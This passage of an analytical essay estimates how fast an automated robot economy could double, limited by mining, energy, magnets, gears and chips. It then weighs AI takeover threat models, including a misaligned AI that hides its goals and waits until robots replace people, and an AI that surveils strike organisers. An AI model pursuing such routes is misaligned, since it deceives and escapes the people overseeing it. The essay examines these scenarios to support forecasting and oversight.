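If new machines start work immediately, the economy doubles every 0.69 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 1.04 years. (The 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2.)

An economy with the wrong mix of machines grows more slowly at first. If 1,200 of the 1,500 machines are in steelworks and only 300 in workshops, there is plenty of steel but little capacity to turn it into machines. Even if every new machine goes into a workshop, the first doubling takes 1.8 years. The second takes just over one year, because by then the mix is nearly right.

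Binder's model does the same with 398 sectors. If x is the list of every sector's yearly output, the economy has to satisfy:

x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x

Here A contains the materials each sector uses up, D the replacements for worn-out equipment, and B the buildings and equipment it needs, all per dollar of output. Everything the economy makes goes into one of these three uses, so people consume nothing. The maximum growth rate is the only value of g that allows this with positive output in every sector.

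### A doubling time of about a year

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and replaces about four full-time workers, because it works around the clock. Data centres run the AI that controls it. The table gives the resulting doubling times in years. Each row adds a cost to those included in the rows above.

| Included in the model | Present working hours | Emergency working hours | Every hour of the year |
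|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Construction delays | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Some output goes to consumers | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Emergency working hours mean factories run day and night, as in wartime, but still stop for maintenance. Construction delays average six months for buildings and one month for equipment. When the model includes everything except consumption, the economy doubles in about 1.2 years at emergency working hours.

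Similar calculations for other rich countries, assuming free labour and no delays, mostly give 1.0 to 1.8 years. Binder could not find reliable data for China, a significant gap because China makes most of the world's humanoids.

The results depend more on the cost of robots and chips than Binder suggests. Binder writes that even a tenfold increase in this cost would not significantly affect growth. In the series, the same increase lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years at present working hours, and to 1.5 years at emergency hours, even before including mining costs and delays. At present hours, the economy would grow 27-fold in ten years instead of 270-fold. A price above Binder's is quite possible, since the parts for a humanoid now cost up to $150,000.

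All these figures assume the production methods of 2017, which suited human workers and wages. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* leaves out offices, driver's cabs and other things that only people need. It also allows cheaper machines that wear out sooner and methods that use more labour. With these changes, the doubling time falls to between four and eight months. This estimate is less certain, partly because Binder relied on the AI model Claude to judge how much cheaper each kind of equipment could be.

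Older production methods would allow surprisingly fast growth. The maximum growth rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947 because companies have replaced workers with machinery. If robot labour were free, a steel mill that needed fifty workers and little equipment could be a better investment than one that needed five workers and a lot of equipment.

One reader of the series calculated that a self-copying machine shop could double in about five weeks, mainly by assuming that everything in it was five times smaller. Many industrial processes run faster at a smaller scale, but the reader pointed out that electric motors are an exception.

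### The first doubling takes longer

Like the example with too many steelworks, the real economy has the wrong mix of industries for maximum growth. Machinery makes up 1.1 percent of American output but would make up 17 percent in an economy growing at the maximum rate. For basic metals, the figures are 0.6 and 6.7 percent.

Binder's transition model starts with the present economy and calculates the fastest way to change its mix of industries without reducing consumption. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because it starts so low. Electricity and other utilities take longest because they are already a large part of the economy and power stations need a lot of capital.

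Binder uses energy output as the best single measure of the economy's size. With realistic construction delays and saving rates, energy output first doubles after roughly four to five years. For example, if the economy invests half its output and new capital takes half a year to come into use, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3. Tearing down houses and shops to reuse their materials would save a few months at most.

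The number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. The first year begins when AI and robots can do all the necessary work, which could be long after today. The figures also assume emergency working hours and no construction delays, so the real build-up would be slower. Binder considers the early years broadly consistent with Epoch AI's range for 2030, though that range is for yearly production and Binder's figures are for robots in existence.

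### Why mining makes little difference

In the two-product economy, making steel took a third of the machines' time. If each tonne of steel took twice as much machine time, the doubling time would rise from 1.04 to 1.39 years. If steel took only one percent of the machines' time, the same increase would hardly affect the doubling time. Mining is about 1 percent of American output, so even large increases in the inputs it needs have little effect on the model's doubling time.

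Binder estimates these increases by assuming that the capital needed to mine a tonne of metal is inversely proportional to the ore grade, the percentage of metal in the ore. If the grade halves, miners have to dig up and crush twice as much rock for each tonne of metal. Studies of mines roughly support this rule, though some find that costs rise faster than it predicts at the mine and more slowly over the whole process, because smelting costs do not depend on the original grade.

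Copper ore now averages about 0.5 percent copper. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the size of the economy would require mining about that much again. Binder expects the ore being mined by the time the economy has doubled to contain 0.37 percent copper, which would require 0.5 ÷ 0.37 ≈ 1.4 times as much capital per tonne of copper. The table gives this multiplier for several metals.

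| Metal | Economy 2 times as large | 5 times as large | 10 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Lithium | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Dysprosium | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

The rule breaks down for very poor ores. Below about 0.1 percent copper, the copper atoms are scattered through ordinary rock instead of forming separate mineral grains, so extracting them could take hundreds of times as much energy. Electrical equipment could mostly switch to aluminium before that happened.

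Dysprosium has the highest multiplier in the table because of the balance problem. Even so, a sevenfold increase would raise the cost of the ore for one robot's dysprosium only from about $30 to $210. Realistic increases for all metals would lengthen the doubling time from 0.88 to about 0.90 years. Even a twentyfold increase for iron, gold, silver and the less common ores would lengthen it only to 1.08 years.

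### Energy is a tighter limit

Oil and gas have much more influence on the results. If extracting them took twenty times as much capital, the economy would take three years to double. Oil is the only resource that would clearly run short. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that building an economy five times as large with present methods would take at least 2,500 billion barrels.

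Such an economy would probably have to switch to electricity, which takes more capital to produce. With solar panels and four hours of battery storage at the prices expected in 2030, the economy would double in about 1.5 years, compared with 0.9 years with today's energy supply. Binder accepts that a reliable grid would need more than four hours of storage, so the actual doubling time would be longer. With nuclear power, the economy would double in about 1.4 years.

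Another way to compare sectors is by how long each takes to produce the amount of its own product that was used, directly and through suppliers, to build it. In an economy that ran on solar panels, this would take electricity producers about 1.6 years, machine-tool makers about a month, and data centres about ten days. The time electricity producers need would limit the whole economy's growth rate to 0.64 per year, so the economy would take at least 1.1 years to double, even if robots cost nothing.

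In the version of the model with today's energy supply and no equipment meant for people, making energy free would raise the maximum growth rate by only about 30 percent. Growth would then be limited by how fast the economy could make machine tools and steel.

Better solar panels could remove much of the energy limit. Binder has sketched a thin plastic panel that would last only a year and could allow energy production to double in weeks. The design depends on technologies that nobody has yet used at scale, and making the panels would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium after a few doublings of world power supply.

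### What the averages can hide

None of the 398 sectors covers dysprosium alone. Rare earth ores share a sector with iron, gold and silver, and precision reducers at best share one with ordinary industrial gears. Robots have no row either, so Binder constructed one from 40 percent machinery, 30 percent electronics, 20 percent motor vehicles and 10 percent electrical equipment, an average that cannot show a shortage of one kind of gear.

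Measuring inputs in dollars makes cheap but essential ones look unimportant. The dysprosium in a humanoid costs about $15 in China, or 0.05 percent of the price of Binder's $30,000 robot. The robot's maker would still have to find that dysprosium or redesign the joints to work without it.

If the total number of robots passes 20 million in the fourth year and then doubles every year, factories must build about 80 million robots in the seventh year and 160 million in the eighth. At the midpoint of Alden's estimates, 100 million humanoids would need 92,000 tonnes of NdPr and 5,700 tonnes of dysprosium-equivalent, which are 1.06 and 1.2 times the total amounts sold in 2024.

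If other users kept buying what they buy now, total rare earth supply would have to roughly double within eight years. That would require growth of about 10 percent a year, well within what miners have achieved before. The next three doublings of robot production, to 800 million a year, would be much harder because supply would have to grow almost fivefold in three years. At the 40 percent annual growth rate of Chinese output in the 1980s, that would take nearly five years.

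Gear production would have to grow much further. One hundred million humanoids would need 2.2 billion gear reducers a year, about 130 times what factories make now. Reaching that in eight years means doubling output about every 14 months. This is slower than the tenfold increase in three years that seems plausible after a demand shock, but gear makers would have to keep up that pace for much longer.

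The check is harder to pass for the United States alone, the economy Binder models. The model holds net exports fixed, so American suppliers would have to provide the additional magnets. The roughly 10 million robots built in the fourth year would need 32,500 tonnes of magnets. The magnet factories planned for 2030 could make that much if they all opened, but American companies still separate very little dysprosium. A real American build-up could therefore fall behind the model within its first few years unless it used imported magnets or ferrite.

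However, most of these machines would not need to be humanoids. Binder uses humanoids because they replace workers one for one, which simplifies the calculations, but expects a real automated economy to rely on industrial arms, self-driving excavators and cranes. Many of these could work without rare earth magnets.

### Chips as a rival bottleneck

A reader of Binder's series suggested that advanced chips, rather than metals or motors, could be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital every year. Chip factories are extremely complex and depend on specialised machines that take a long time to make, so more spending might not expand them fast enough.

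Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that chips would be only a small part of the capital in a fast-growing economy, and that expanding chip production could make up for long lead times. But Binder had not studied chips in detail and conceded that a bottleneck might be "hidden within a larger sector". A later part of the series models delays for chip factories separately, which has little effect on the overall growth rate, but it assumes that AI greatly shortens those delays.

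The number of chips the robots would need is far more uncertain than the number of magnets. Binder uses a 2020 estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith of the computing power needed to match a human brain. At Carlsmith's central figure, one server with eight processors could control 30 robots. The computing for each robot would cost about $14,000, and 100 million robots would need some 27 million processors. But Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. At its upper end, each robot would need a hundred times as much computing, costing $1.4 million, and chips would almost certainly run short before magnets.

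Binder expects the cost of computing to keep falling, so even a severe chip shortage might not last. Robots also don't need all the abilities of a human mind to dig a trench or tend a machine.

### If mines take years, can robots double every year?

Readers of Davidson and Hadshar's note raised a different objection, that raw material prices would soar as soon as robot factories needed large amounts, and that new mines take many years to plan and build.

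Davidson replied that a three-year construction time does not stop robots from doubling every year. The number of robots would grow eightfold in three years, so builders could open eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle as in the one before. This would take a larger share of the robots' work, but mines need much less capital in total than factories do.

The mathematics supports Davidson in the long run. In a toy model from Binder's series, an economy has one kind of capital, and each unit produces k new units a year, which start work after a delay of L years. Its growth rate g satisfies:

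g = k × e^(−gL)

With k = 1 and no delay, this economy doubles every 0.69 years. With a three-year delay on everything it builds, it still doubles every two years. If the delay applied only to mines, it would slow growth much less.

The difficulty comes at the start, when no mines begun earlier to supply robots are about to open. For the first three years, robot makers have to rely on existing supply, projects already under way and whatever they can take from other buyers. After that, they need mines that were started well ahead of demand. To supply the 80 million robots built in the seventh year of Binder's path, mining companies would have to break ground in the fourth, when robots would use only about a tenth of the world's magnet metals. A company that remembered Molycorp's bankruptcy might wait for firm orders. A government or an AI system planning the whole build-up could order the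 mines in time if it trusted its forecast.

Davidson and Hadshar also expect substitution and better mining to help. Forethought argues that historically "resource bottlenecks have never capped GDP growth". One commenter replied that people spent most of human history at the limit of what their land could feed, and that growth would have been much faster with unlimited good land. Both are partly right. Modern economies have found ways around shortages, but usually over decades, and an industry that doubled every year would have very little time to look for them.

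### Tasks that resist automation

Many economists doubt that growth would be explosive, because making almost anything involves many different tasks, and any that machines can't do would hold back the rest. For example, a factory with a million robots would soon stop if nobody could repair them. This limit would apply even if raw materials were plentiful.

Binder answers that workers freed from automated tasks could do the remaining ones. Suppose production involves 20 tasks that take equal amounts of labour, and machines learn to do 19. If all the workers move to the last task, output can grow 20-fold, or just over four doublings, before labour runs short again. Binder expects machines to have learned the last task by then. If machines could do only 16 of the 20 tasks, output could grow fivefold.

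The simple calculation assumes that workers can switch jobs easily. An office worker might learn to load a truck in a day, but it takes years to learn to adjust a gear-grinding machine or find out why a separation plant is producing impure metal. The last tasks to be automated could well be those that few people can do. In that case, the supply of skilled workers would limit growth much sooner than in the calculation.

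Standard growth theory gives economists less reason to doubt that AI could accelerate growth than they might expect. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* explains that basic models predict accelerating growth if machines replace all human labour, because a larger economy produces more new ideas. It describes this as strong but imperfect evidence, since other bottlenecks may be keeping growth at its present rate.

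Some of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about AI. In one widely cited forecast, by a Nobel laureate, AI adds about 1 percent to American GDP over ten years. Binder objects that the forecast essentially assumes AI will be no more capable than it was in 2023. The forecast is also about GDP, whereas Binder counts physical output. In Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, the Stanford economist Phil Trammell points out that real GDP "is not a quantity" and that new products complicate what it measures. Steel and machinery output could double every year while measured GDP grew more slowly, because goods that robots make in huge amounts would become very cheap.

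Davidson, Hadshar and Binder assume full automation and calculate what would follow, so none of these models shows that it will happen. Binder wrote in August 2026 that AI systems were still not close to doing all the work people can do. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". If robots still could not do a substantial part of factory and mining work, the estimates that assume human workers would be a better guide to how many robots the world could build.

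## Arguments about takeover: how many machines an AI would need

An AI takeover might not require an automated economy at all. How far a shortage of actuators would hold an AI system back depends on what it needs machines for, and the possible aims differ enormously in scale:

- doing great harm, or coercing people by threatening it
- holding power while people still do most of the physical work
- surviving and growing without any people
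- producing more than every rival

Coercion might take no new robots, whereas outproducing every rival could take hundreds of millions.

### Harm and coercion

The most extreme harm is extinction, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied in 2025. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team started from the hypothesis that people are too numerous, adaptable and spread out for AI to kill them all. They concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Disease or very powerful greenhouse gases could in principle kill everyone, but only if an AI overcame immense practical obstacles.

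According to Vermeer, an AI would have to aim to cause human extinction, control key physical systems, get people to help while hiding its actions, and keep operating without people once society began to collapse. Only the last of these requires large numbers of robots.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, objects in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an AI could take control without killing nearly so many people. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about one death for every 8,000 people in the country. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded and could have bombed other cities. A conqueror may therefore need to kill few people but still need a lot of force.

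An AI without an army could try to use other people's, by paying people, persuading them or deceiving them about what they were working on. In *AI 2027*, a scenario of how advanced AI might develop, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine American defence officials who worry less about a rogue AI acting alone than about one allied with a hostile country. They compare such an AI to Hernán Cortés, who destroyed the Aztec capital with an army of mostly local allies.

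Cortés had his own soldiers, though, and his allies already had reasons to fight the Aztecs. A government that sheltered a rogue AI could also switch it off if the alliance went badly. Hired or deceived helpers might work out what was going on, and each additional helper makes a leak more likely.

Existing vehicles and drones could also provide some force. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, found that navigation is robots' most mature ability. Mining companies already run thousands of self-driving trucks. But even long-endurance drones typically fly for only about two hours, and people have to recharge, load and repair them. An AI that seized a fleet of drones would therefore need some people to cooperate to keep using it for long.

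A shortage of gears or dysprosium would barely affect an AI that relied on people and existing machines. Computer security and control over weapons would matter far more.

### Holding power while people do the work

An AI that seized power would still need people to run mines, power stations and chip factories. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a research group that tests AI systems, argues in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) that AI systems could plausibly take over and keep firm control despite this dependence.

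Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, described what this might look like in a debate with Cotra for Asterisk. An AI would make all the important decisions, and people wearing cameras and earpieces would carry out its instructions. He thinks this could become technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost, but he doubts people would accept it.

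The AI would therefore need a way to enforce its orders. If it used one armed robot for every 300 people, roughly the density of police in many countries, it would need 27 million robots to cover the world. These would take almost three years to build, even at ten million a year. For a country of 50 million people, it would need about 170,000, less than a year's output at the rate Denain and Rivière expect for the end of 2027.

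An AI might need far fewer robots if it relied on human police, as dictators do. But police can refuse orders or change sides, and a robot shortage would leave the AI exposed to that risk for longer.

Hiroshi Yamakawa (2024) points out in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* that people can bargain with AI systems for as long as those systems depend on human labour. He suggests that humanity might delay self-sufficient AI to keep this leverage, but warns that doing so could entrench a conflict with AI systems whose goals include survival.

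An AI's dependence on people limits its power only if enough of them can act together, and a strike against an AI would be hard to organise. The power stations that run data centres also supply homes and hospitals, so workers who shut them down would harm themselves and their families. An AI that monitored their messages could also identify the organisers early.

### Two forecasts of self-sufficient AI

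Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as a population of AI systems that, with the machines and factories that support it, could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. It would have to maintain its power supply and buildings, replace worn-out chips, and eventually find new sources of energy and materials.

Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten. Lee thinks there is less than a 10 percent chance that one will exist within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that one will never exist.

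In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides the automation of AI production into stages. AI production here means everything needed to make and run AI, including chip factories and power stations. At "adequacy", machines could just about keep production going without people. At "parity", losing the machines' work would slow production more than losing the people's. At "supremacy", production would rise if people left.

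Cotra expects AI to automate AI research first. She thinks automating production would then depend mainly on deploying AI in enough places and "manufacturing enough actuators for it to operate." She doubts that physical bottlenecks, regulation and company culture would delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI systems had the necessary abilities.

Lee expects physical industries to move much more slowly. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots from Starship were delivering lunches. They worked well, and he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. Starship has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still uncommon in most places. Lee suspects that maintenance costs and thin profit margins, rather than the technology, slowed their spread.

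### Bodies or brains?

Cotra and Lee agree that current humanoid robots are not very useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is the software that controls them, while Lee thinks their bodies also fall well short of human ones, especially human hands, which have dense touch sensors and can adjust their grip very precisely.

People have done skilled work with much worse hands. Binder notes that amputees have farmed and welded with prostheses made of two rigid hooks with no sense of touch. Workers have also handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the 1940s. Simple machines can do difficult jobs if whoever controls them is skilled enough.

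Recent robots provide further evidence of this. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of dexterity challenges said he had expected turning a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensors. Robots from Physical Intelligence did both within months, using only cameras. But Rivière and Denain report an average success rate of only about 52 percent across these challenges, and the robot was roughly five times slower than a person at using a key.

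Rivière and Denain conclude that the main obstacle is transfer, the ability to cope with new objects, places and tasks without much retraining. Warehouse robots reliably pick up thousands of kinds of object, because companies can design the warehouse around the robots. Robots have barely begun to assemble flat-pack furniture. In the best demonstration, a robot positioned identical planks while a person drove all the screws.

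Robots' failure rates depend heavily on which tasks researchers choose. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports a Stanford finding that humanoids still fail at about 88 percent of household tasks. Yet Physical Intelligence's robots fold T-shirts and shorts correctly 95 percent of the time.

General-purpose AI models are starting to help control robots, but they still do poorly when they direct the movements themselves. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, tested language models connected to simulated and real robots. When a model had to direct a robot arm's movements itself, it completed at most 5.5 percent of tasks. No model could get a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor. Keeping a legged robot balanced takes about 83 commands a second, and the models produced fewer than one.

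Newer models generally beat older ones, and the models did much better when they supervised a separate controller that could already walk or grasp. An AI can therefore plan the job and leave the joint movements for balance and grip to a smaller, faster program.

So far the evidence favours Cotra's view that software is the bigger problem. We still don't know whether present bodies would be good enough with better software, because engineers have little chance to discover what a robot's hands can't do when it rarely finishes a job. Batteries are already a clear weakness. Rivière and Denain found that the best four-legged robots run for only about two hours on a charge.

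### Robots that break every week

Lee's other main concern is reliability. A human body can work for decades and repair many of its own injuries. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week would be useless to most businesses, even if it could do the work.

Cotra asked whether forecasters should extrapolate the trend if production of good humanoids doubled every year. Lee agreed that production and cost tend to follow predictable trends once they get going, but said that reliability does not. Ten years ago, software from the self-driving car company Waymo already handled 99 percent of situations, but nobody could predict how long the remaining 1 percent would take.

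Reliability also determines how many actuators a robot workforce needs. If each robot lasted only a week, keeping 1,000 of them at work would take 52,000 new robots a year, about as many as the world now makes. If robots could instead be repaired, but each needed one new actuator a week, ten million robots would use 520 million replacement actuators a year. That is more than twice as many as it takes to build ten million new humanoids. If each robot needed only one new actuator a year, they would use ten million.

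The main joints would probably fail less often than weekly, since good strain wave gears can already last over 20,000 hours. Rivière and Denain describe a robot that worked for 24 hours without help, folding more than 850 napkins. But folding napkins puts little strain on a machine, and a robot in a mine would have to survive dust, knocks and heavy loads.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

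Robots with excellent bodies might still not know how to do the work. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that aren't in any manual.

Cotra replied that chip factories can't keep up with demand, so companies will have good reasons to train AI systems on this knowledge while the experts are still there. She also said AI systems may become so good at learning that they could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

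Lee was less sure that automation would be profitable. He expects that chip factories have already automated most routine tasks and that the remaining workers fix unusual faults. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that a lack of trained workers is one of the main obstacles to building chip factories in the United States, which suggests that automating their work could be very profitable.

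The same problem affects the supply of actuators. An AI system that controlled a million robots could still struggle with its first rare earth plant, as Molycorp did, or with its first gear factory. It might learn faster than people did, especially if it could share what it learned across plants, but it would still have to wait to see how each batch of metal turned out and how each gear wore.

### Thousands of people or tens of millions?

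Cotra can imagine an AI civilisation with millions of robots that needs only a few thousand people for the awkward tasks that remain. Lee thinks it would need far more people, perhaps tens of millions, because those tasks are scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for one percent of the work, somebody has to be in Chile to do it.

Neither of them has a count, but Cotra guesses that AI today depends on tens of millions of people. She wants researchers to map every step of AI production and track how that number changes. If the number fell to a few thousand, a small group of coerced people or willing helpers could keep a hostile AI running.

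By a rough calculation, replacing these 30 million workers would take 26 to 86 million robots. A robot that works 20 hours a day works 140 hours a week, 3.5 times as many as someone with a 40-hour job. But Rivière and Denain find that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, so each would do the work of 0.35 to 1.2 workers. If robots worked as fast as people, fewer than 9 million would be enough, so better control software could reduce the number needed by up to 90%.

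Production on that scale would take several years. Suppose demand soared at the end of 2027, manufacturers built ten million humanoids in 2030, and output doubled every year after that. If few of the robots wore out, the total would pass 26 million in late 2031 and 86 million in early 2033, about four to five years after demand soared. That is longer than Cotra's couple of years, even though ten million is the top of the range that Denain and Rivière call plausible for 2030.

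Her estimate is easier to defend if, as she expects, automation is well under way before AI reaches the required ability. Many of the 30 million jobs would also go to self-driving trucks, cranes and fixed arms rather than humanoids. But a severe shortage of actuators could easily delay self-sufficiency by several years.

### Could an AI afford to kill everyone early?

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, argues that an AI that killed everyone today would also destroy itself. Power stations need operators and spare parts. AI chips last only about five to seven years, and replacing them requires a supply chain spread across several countries. An AI with long-term goals would therefore have a strong reason not to kill everyone today.

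The AI could practise all the necessary skills first, but AI Impacts thinks people would notice an AI making chips or running its own power grid much more easily than an AI lying about its goals. An AI could also try to control the people who have these skills. It would then need experts in many countries to cooperate, and they would be harder to win over than a small, carefully chosen group.

A reader replied that the post lists obstacles but contains no serious attempt to find ways around them. The reader suggested imagining someone with as much influence as companies might soon give AI systems, such as the chief financial officer of a medium-sized technology company, and asking what that person could do to help an AI keep running without people.

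The simplest way for an AI to get around the problem is to wait. In *AI 2027*, the misaligned AI doesn't try to escape from its data centre, because people will give it more and more responsibility as long as it seems trustworthy. In the ending where it takes over, it kills everyone only after factories have built enough robots that it no longer needs people. The self-destruction argument therefore makes an early attack less likely, but doesn't protect against an AI that waits.

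It is also unclear how many robots an AI would need to start with. Suppose everyone died, leaving one very capable AI, running on a chip connected to solar panels, with only two remote-controlled robots. The robots could collect more chips and panels and build more robots from salvaged parts. Actuators would not be scarce at first, because the five million industrial robots in today's factories contain up to 30 million precision reducers, enough for about 1.4 million humanoids.

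Time would be the harder limit. If two robots doubled their number every year, there would be only 128 after six years, when many of their chips might be failing. If there were 100,000 robots at the start, slightly more than the number of humanoids that now exist, there would be 6.4 million. An AI might make its chips last much longer by cooling them well, and it could try making new ones with simpler methods that are too slow to be profitable today.

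The long supply chains behind modern machines are a serious problem for this scenario. Without people, most electricity grids would fail within days or weeks. An AI chip draws about a kilowatt, so keeping one running day and night would take a dozen or so rooftop panels and batteries. An AI could manage that for a few chips but not for a large data centre. Salvaged robots would also keep breaking, and the AI would have to learn thousands of repair and manufacturing jobs with very little computing power.

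Whether such a small start could work therefore depends on how many chips a highly capable AI needs, which nobody knows. Yamakawa asked several chatbots to rate the difficulty of 21 technologies that AI would need to sustain itself, and concluded that complete self-sufficiency could take more than a century without human help. Chatbot opinions from 2024 are weak evidence, but his finding that self-sufficiency would take longer without human help makes sense. An AI would gain a great deal by keeping people alive and cooperative until they had built what it needed.

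### Machines without motors

Cotra argues that robots may not be the only route to self-sufficiency. A superintelligent AI might direct laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that can reproduce themselves. Bacteria can already do so within hours, using common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Self-reproducing machines of this kind would not need gears or rare earth magnets, so a shortage of actuators would not limit them.

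Lee accepts that enough very capable AI systems would probably find something eventually, but thinks it could take decades. He compares it to flight, where engineers can build aircraft that outperform birds in some ways but are nowhere near building a machine with a bird's energy efficiency that can land on a branch.

Cotra finds it hard to confidently rule out this route, and she and Lee disagree about how quickly an AI far more intelligent than people could develop radically new technology. Even the fastest researcher would need experiments, which people or ordinary robots would have to carry out at first. The route would need few actuators, but in its early stages it would depend on laboratories that people own and can inspect.

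### Outproducing every rival

The people who control advanced AI could also use it to gain power over others. Binder points out that if economies double every year, a country with a two-year head start produces four times as much as a rival that started out the same size. It could put that output into weapons and would need fewer and fewer soldiers to use them.

The advantage from a lead depends heavily on how fast the economy grows. Binder estimates that an economy reinvesting only half its output would double every 20 months, and a two-year lead would then give about 2.3 times the production. In the early years, when the first doubling takes four to five years, the same lead would give only about 1.4 times the production, so a country that started with half its rival's industry would still be behind.

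Supply chains matter most here, because this kind of power depends on who grows faster, and an embargo could let a follower overtake the leader. Suppose two countries start with equal industries. The leader begins expanding two years earlier but doubles its output only every two years because it can't buy enough magnets, while the follower doubles every year. The follower catches up four years after the leader began. China's hold on the magnet supply could therefore matter more than a modest American lead in AI.

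In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian country that lost the race to build advanced AI could still win the race to build factories. Its government could override local opposition to mines and order companies to share designs. One listener doubted that even a superintelligent planner could do without market prices, which reveal what people want and what work they are willing to do. Losing that information would matter less in an economy whose main product was more machines.

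Davidson and MacAskill also suggest that a country with twice its rival's GDP might have the equivalent of a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. The figure may come from the fact that an economy growing at 2.3 percent a year doubles in about 30 years. However, past growth came largely from better technology, while Binder's model assumes that technology stays the same. Having twice as many of today's drones would not be equivalent to having drones from 30 years in the future, and even a much richer country would still face a rival's nuclear weapons.

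Automation could also change the balance of power within countries. Governments have always depended on their citizens for taxes and military service, which has given citizens some influence over them. Binder compares an automated state to one that lives on oil revenue and can ignore its people. A shortage of robots would constrain such a government, because it would have to keep human workers and soldiers reasonably content.

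A company that controlled both AI and factories might become a rival to its own government. One commenter on *A History of the Future, 2025-2040*, a scenario posted on LessWrong, argued that the leading AI companies would effectively replace the US government because their robots would give them a monopoly on force. Another replied that politicians are good at recognising threats to their power, and that several competing companies would face a single government. The government's best chance of stopping the companies would come early, while they still depended on outside suppliers for motors and gears.

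### Would a robot build-up give warning?

A large robot workforce would be hard to hide because it would need factories, mines and a great deal of electricity. Building it would take several years even under favourable conditions, while AI software could improve much faster. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace an AI company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. On Denain and Rivière's figures, the world would have only a few hundred thousand humanoids in mid-2028.

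Lee suggests watching the number of humanoids, their cost and how easily owners can repair them. If robots improved quickly but companies built few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people were still essential. Cotra suggests tracking the quality of robot hands and how many steps of chip and power production still need people.

Interpreting a build-up is harder, because companies would build the same factories and robots whether or not the AI running them was trustworthy. Automation would be profitable either way. In *AI 2027*, a hostile AI gains power largely because people keep trusting it with more. Counting robots would show how much AI systems still depended on people, but not what the systems' goals were.

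Control of robots built for ordinary work could also shift without any visible build-up. For example, a software update might put a million warehouse robots under a different controller overnight. Inspectors would therefore need to know how many robots there were, who could update them, and whether their owners could switch them off locally.

Governments might notice in time and still do nothing. Binder thinks a lasting ban is unlikely, because any country that allowed the robots would become much richer than its neighbours. Slowing the build-up may be more realistic than stopping it, particularly while a few firms make most of the world's precision gears and machine tools. But the countries where those firms are based would have to cooperate, and they might prefer to get ahead of one another.

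A visible build-up could also provoke a war. In *AI 2027*, American officials plan possible attacks on Chinese data centres, and some Chinese officials urge action against Taiwan, before either country has a large robot workforce. A government that expected its rival to have four times its production in two years might attack while the two were still evenly matched.
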